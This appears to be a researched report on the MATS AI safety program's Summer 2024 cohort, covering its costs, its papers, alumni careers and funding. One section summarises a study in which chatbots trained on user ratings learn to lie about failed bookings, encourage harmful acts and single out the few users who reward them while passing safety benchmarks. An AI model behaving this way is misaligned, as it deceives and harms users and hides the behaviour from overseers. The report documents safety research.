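Scholars who stayed for an extension cost more. MATS told them to apply for outside grants during the program to pay for housing, office space and daily expenses. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded $709,567 for an extension for up to ten mentors and scholars, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. That is at least about $71,000 a person, nearly twice the estimated full cost of a summer place. The notice doesn't name the cohort.

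### The comparison with AI Safety Camp

In early 2024, people in the effective altruism community were debating whether to fund AI Safety Camp, a mostly online program in which teams work part-time on research projects. One argument for funding it was that MATS cost about 50 times as much per participant. The camp cost $600 to $3,000 per participant, and someone in the debate guessed that MATS cost around $50,000, including stipends. Based on the estimates above of $24,400 to $38,600, a place at MATS cost 8 to 64 times as much as one at the camp. The ratio depends mostly on the camp's budget.

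The reply was that a participant is not the same as a new researcher. The camp's organizers had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a research consultancy, which produced a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. It assumed 100 participants a year, of whom 5-10% became researchers. A budget of $60,000 and a rate of 5% gives $12,000 per researcher; $300,000 and 10% gives $30,000. Pairing the lower budget with the higher rate gives $6,000, and pairing the higher budget with the lower rate gives $60,000. If MATS were 50 times more expensive by this measure too, each new researcher would cost it $600,000 to $1.5 million, which could only be true if hardly any of its scholars went into the field.

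The reply greatly narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even on the generous assumption that every MATS scholar becomes a researcher. In the winter, 37% said they would have been doing alignment research anyway. If the summer cohort was similar, only 63% were additions to the field, at a cost of about $61,000 each. That is two to ten times the camp's estimates of $6,000 to $30,000, and slightly above even its pessimistic estimate of $60,000. The camp's figures may also be too low, since they don't exclude participants who would have become researchers without it.

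MATS's better defense is that researchers differ in how much they contribute. Rocket and colleagues believe that most of the program's impact comes from a small number of exceptional people, so they accept such a demanding selection process. On these figures, the two programs would be equally good value if the average researcher MATS adds were worth roughly two to ten times as much as the average one the camp adds.

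## What the cohort produced and what funders did next

Whether a MATS researcher is worth several times as much as one from AI Safety Camp depends on what the scholars go on to do, and there is little systematic evidence of that for the Summer 2024 cohort. MATS published retrospectives on the two previous cohorts, but apparently never on this one. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, for instance, reports that mentors strongly endorsed 94% of that summer's scholars to continue their research. Summer 2024 has no comparable figures, only a short paragraph by MATS, some papers by the scholars and a few career pages.

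### MATS's three claims for the cohort

According to a paragraph on scholars' profiles, including MATS's profile of Guang-Yuan Hao, the cohort researched manipulation by AI models, contributed to a prize-winning paper on debate, and started a new organization, Decode Research. Only the manipulation research is clearly from Summer 2024.

Most of the work behind *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) must predate the cohort. The first version appeared on 9 February 2024, more than four months before the summer program began. The last revision came on 25 July, so a summer scholar could have helped with late changes, and co-author Ethan Perez was a MATS mentor that summer. In the study, AI models argued for different answers to a question while a non-expert judge chose between them. With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time,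 up from 48% with simple baselines, and human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60%. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, probably came out of the winter cohort. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* names Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and Johnny Lin as members. Bloom was a scholar in Winter 2023-24, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS has elsewhere credited Decode to a scholar on the extension that followed the winter program, from April to July 2024. Bloom's profile also includes the paragraph about the summer cohort, so MATS seems to reuse it for people from other cohorts. If the founders set up Decode during the summer, that might explain the mix-up.

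### Manipulation by models trained on user feedback

*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* was a product of "MATS 6.0 and 6.1", the summer program and its extension, according to its LessWrong post.

AI companies usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but they are increasingly interested in free ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and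 less of what they disliked. They wrote scenarios for therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky behavior, and politics, and had an AI model generate 128,000 different starting points.

Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

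The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

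Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, making it look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

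The researchers simulated all the users and designed their feedback. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because a small minority of such users is enough to produce the harmful behavior. The researchers also found harmful behavior after training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. MATS mentions only that workshops accepted the paper, but Williams and colleagues also presented it at ICLR 2025, one of the field's main conferences.

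### Three more papers

Two of the other papers use sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list by combining a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents correspond to a recognizable concept. In a common version called TopK, every token gets the same number of latents, k, however much there is to represent.

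*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removed this restriction by choosing the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2, and the latents have strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 1 on one token and 3, 1, 0 and 0 on another. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers overall, so the first token gets three latents (9, 8 and 7) and the second gets one (3), which is still an average of 2 per token.

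The idea came out of Nanda's group in MATS 6.0, according to *BatchTopK*, a LessWrong post from July 2024. The post included a warning that the result, based on a single set of runs, might be a fluke, but it held up in the December paper. BatchTopK reconstructed the internal numbers of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, more accurately than TopK. It used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The comparison with JumpReLU, a stronger competitor, was mixed. On Gemma, BatchTopK's reconstructions were more accurate at every setting, but they preserved the model's predictions better only when k was 16, the lowest value tried. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were easier for people to interpret.

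Other researchers still use the method two years later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every autoencoder in the paper, and *VFUSE* (2026) applies it to proteins such as toxins. In *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues propose a replacement for the method, which they criticize for creating an "activation lottery" in which a few very strong latents can crowd out weaker, more informative ones.

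*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used existing sparse autoencoders to study why language models make things up. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some of the autoencoders' latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" latent, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer almost every question. Strengthening a "known" latent made it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

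Ferrando and Obeso did this work at MATS, but their paper doesn't name a cohort. It came out in November 2024, and it and the BatchTopK paper each acknowledge discussions with the other's authors, so Ferrando and Obeso were probably there in the summer too.

The last paper is about controlling where a model stores what it learns. Turner and Cloud say its four main authors were in MATS 6.0, where Alex Turner mentored them. During ordinary training, each example can change any part of a neural network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the training updates by a mask chosen separately for each example. In most of their experiments, a mask value of 1 let an update through to a part of the network and 0 blocked it. Developers could use this to confine dangerous knowledge to one region and then delete that region.

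In one experiment, the scholars trained a small model on children's stories, aiming to make it bad at stories about trees and forests. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed the ability more thoroughly than leaving the labeled stories out of training, though the model also got worse at other stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute the more thorough removal to "absorption", meaning that once a region of the model has learned something from labeled examples, the model also uses that region for similar unlabeled examples and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

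They then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "DNA" and "influenza". Deleting the region damaged the model generally, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two biology texts. The model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on texts about dangerous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation only lowered the increase on the biology texts to 0.171, so the model had lost knowledge of more than those words. The result is promising, but the effect is modest and the model is small, and Cloud and colleagues admit that the method is sensitive to its settings.

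The virology result depended on the extra computing grant that Nanda directed to the group through Manifund. The group revised the paper during ICLR's review and then resubmitted it to ICML, so it evidently didn't get into ICLR. Readers on LessWrong were more enthusiastic. One reviewer of *Gradient Routing* said they would "not be shocked" if its descendants became essential to AI safety by 2030. Another reader called it one of the ten best posts of 2024 but expected it to reduce AI risk only slightly. Two of the paper's authors later advised further projects based on it.

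MATS was rarely the only supporter of this research. It paid for two of the manipulation paper's six authors and some of the computing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave free use of their models for that paper, and the Center for AI Safety provided more computing. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for gradient routing. AI Safety Support funded Bussmann and Leask, which fits its role as the source of stipends.

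About ten scholars, or a ninth of the cohort, worked on these four papers. The papers are among the cohort's most visible work, so they are a poor guide to its average output. None of them covers governance, the summer's new track.

### Careers, and what scholars would have done anyway

Two of the gradient routing authors, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, took jobs at Anthropic. Cloud works on alignment there and, as MATS's *Team Shard* shows, now mentors MATS scholars. Cloud became a co-mentor at the start of the very next cohort, in which scholars wrote *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper that NeurIPS 2025 selected as a spotlight. This is the best example from the summer of how MATS is supposed to work, since a scholar who becomes a mentor eases the shortage of mentors. (Critics of the flow of scholars to AI companies might be less pleased about the employer.)

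MATS doesn't seem to have published career figures for the whole summer cohort. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person was working on making AI more capable.

People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer such a survey. The true share of alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't respond were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey data aren't enough to give a narrower one.

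The 36 scholars who stayed for the spring 2024 extension are closer in time to the summer cohort. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered questions about their careers. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. The two Anthropic hires from the summer cohort therefore look unusual, although that cohort also had more time to find jobs.

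None of these figures shows what MATS caused. In the survey of 72 alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. When asked what difference MATS had made, 78% said their work would "possibly" or "probably" have gone unpublished without it, a figure that includes those who thought this only possible. Alumni could give more than one answer, and 14% said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, while 10% said by more than six.

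The summer's papers suggest that MATS made more difference for some people than for others. Micah Carroll, a UC Berkeley researcher with a National Science Foundation fellowship, already worked on manipulation by AI systems and pitched the user feedback project to two scholars at the start of the program. He might well have done some version of it without them, but it would probably have been slower or smaller, because one of the two, Marcus Williams, wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. The case for MATS is stronger for gradient routing, because all four main authors were scholars and they thank MATS for making their collaboration possible. But Cloud already had a doctorate in statistics and experience of applied AI research at Riot Games and Amazon, and could plausibly have entered the field another way.

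### Money for extensions and later cohorts

All four papers appeared between October and December 2024, after the ten-week program had ended. Many scholars on the previous extension told MATS that the extension was often the only part of the program in which they produced work they could show to others. The summer grants therefore paid for the start of this research, and extension funding probably paid for much of the rest. Williams and Constantin Weisser, who co-wrote the manipulation paper, both received extension support.

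In October 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars. The grant was most likely for the summer cohort's extension, since the winter cohort's extension had ended in July and the next program didn't start until January. Open Philanthropy describes the grant as following its November 2023 support, which was for the winter cohort, but it described its June 2024 grants to MATS Research the same way. If the summer extension was about as large as the previous one, which had 36 scholars, the other participants must have had different funding.

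| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | An extension, probably for Summer 2024 |
| December 2024 | $660,000 | Research costs for Winter 2024-25 |
| 2025 | $2,321,550 | Research projects from Winter 2024-25 |
| May 2025 | $23,648,000 | General support for two years |

Open Philanthropy made all of these awards. It restricted the December grant to the winter cohort, and the grant arrived too late to help the summer scholars. The $2,321,550 award was a pair of grants for the same winter cohort.

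The largest grant by far is the $23,648,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded MATS in May 2025. The figure comes from a third-party copy of the grant notice that carries a warning about its sourcing, but it is almost certainly right, because MATS received $11,823,980 from the same funder on 23 July 2025. That is $20 less than half the total, or one year's share.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid MATS Research $20.0 million in 2025, nearly three times the $7.1 million they paid in 2024, including the awards to AI Safety Support. The cohorts grew much less. MATS planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, its largest program so far, compared with 90 scholars and 40 mentors in Summer 2024. Much of the new money has probably gone into keeping scholars for longer. Extensions now last 6 to 12 months instead of four, and MATS accepts about 80% of the scholars who apply for one.

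### Renewed funding as evidence

Most of the early grants behind this growth can't be evidence that the summer cohort succeeded. Open Philanthropy paid for the next cohort in the same joint award as this one, before the summer scholars had started work. Its decision in May 2025 is more informative, because by then it could have read the papers and seen where some scholars had gone. It also committed two years of general support to an organization it had previously funded a cohort or two at a time, which it would have been unlikely to do if the summer had been a disappointment.

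However, Open Philanthropy doesn't assess the summer cohort in its notice. It could have reached the same decision because of earlier alumni, or because it thought AI safety had become more urgent and wanted more researchers of any kind. It had also backed MATS from the beginning, so it was partly judging its own past decisions.

A second funder with a different method, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), paid MATS $289,000 in 2025, less than half of the $639,000 it had recommended in 2024. SFF's process takes account of an applicant's other funding, and MATS had just been promised more than $23 million, so a smaller grant was likely even if the recommenders' opinion of MATS hadn't changed.

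Donors other than Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave only about 4% of the cash that MATS Research received in 2025, so its growth since Summer 2024 depends almost entirely on one funder's judgment.
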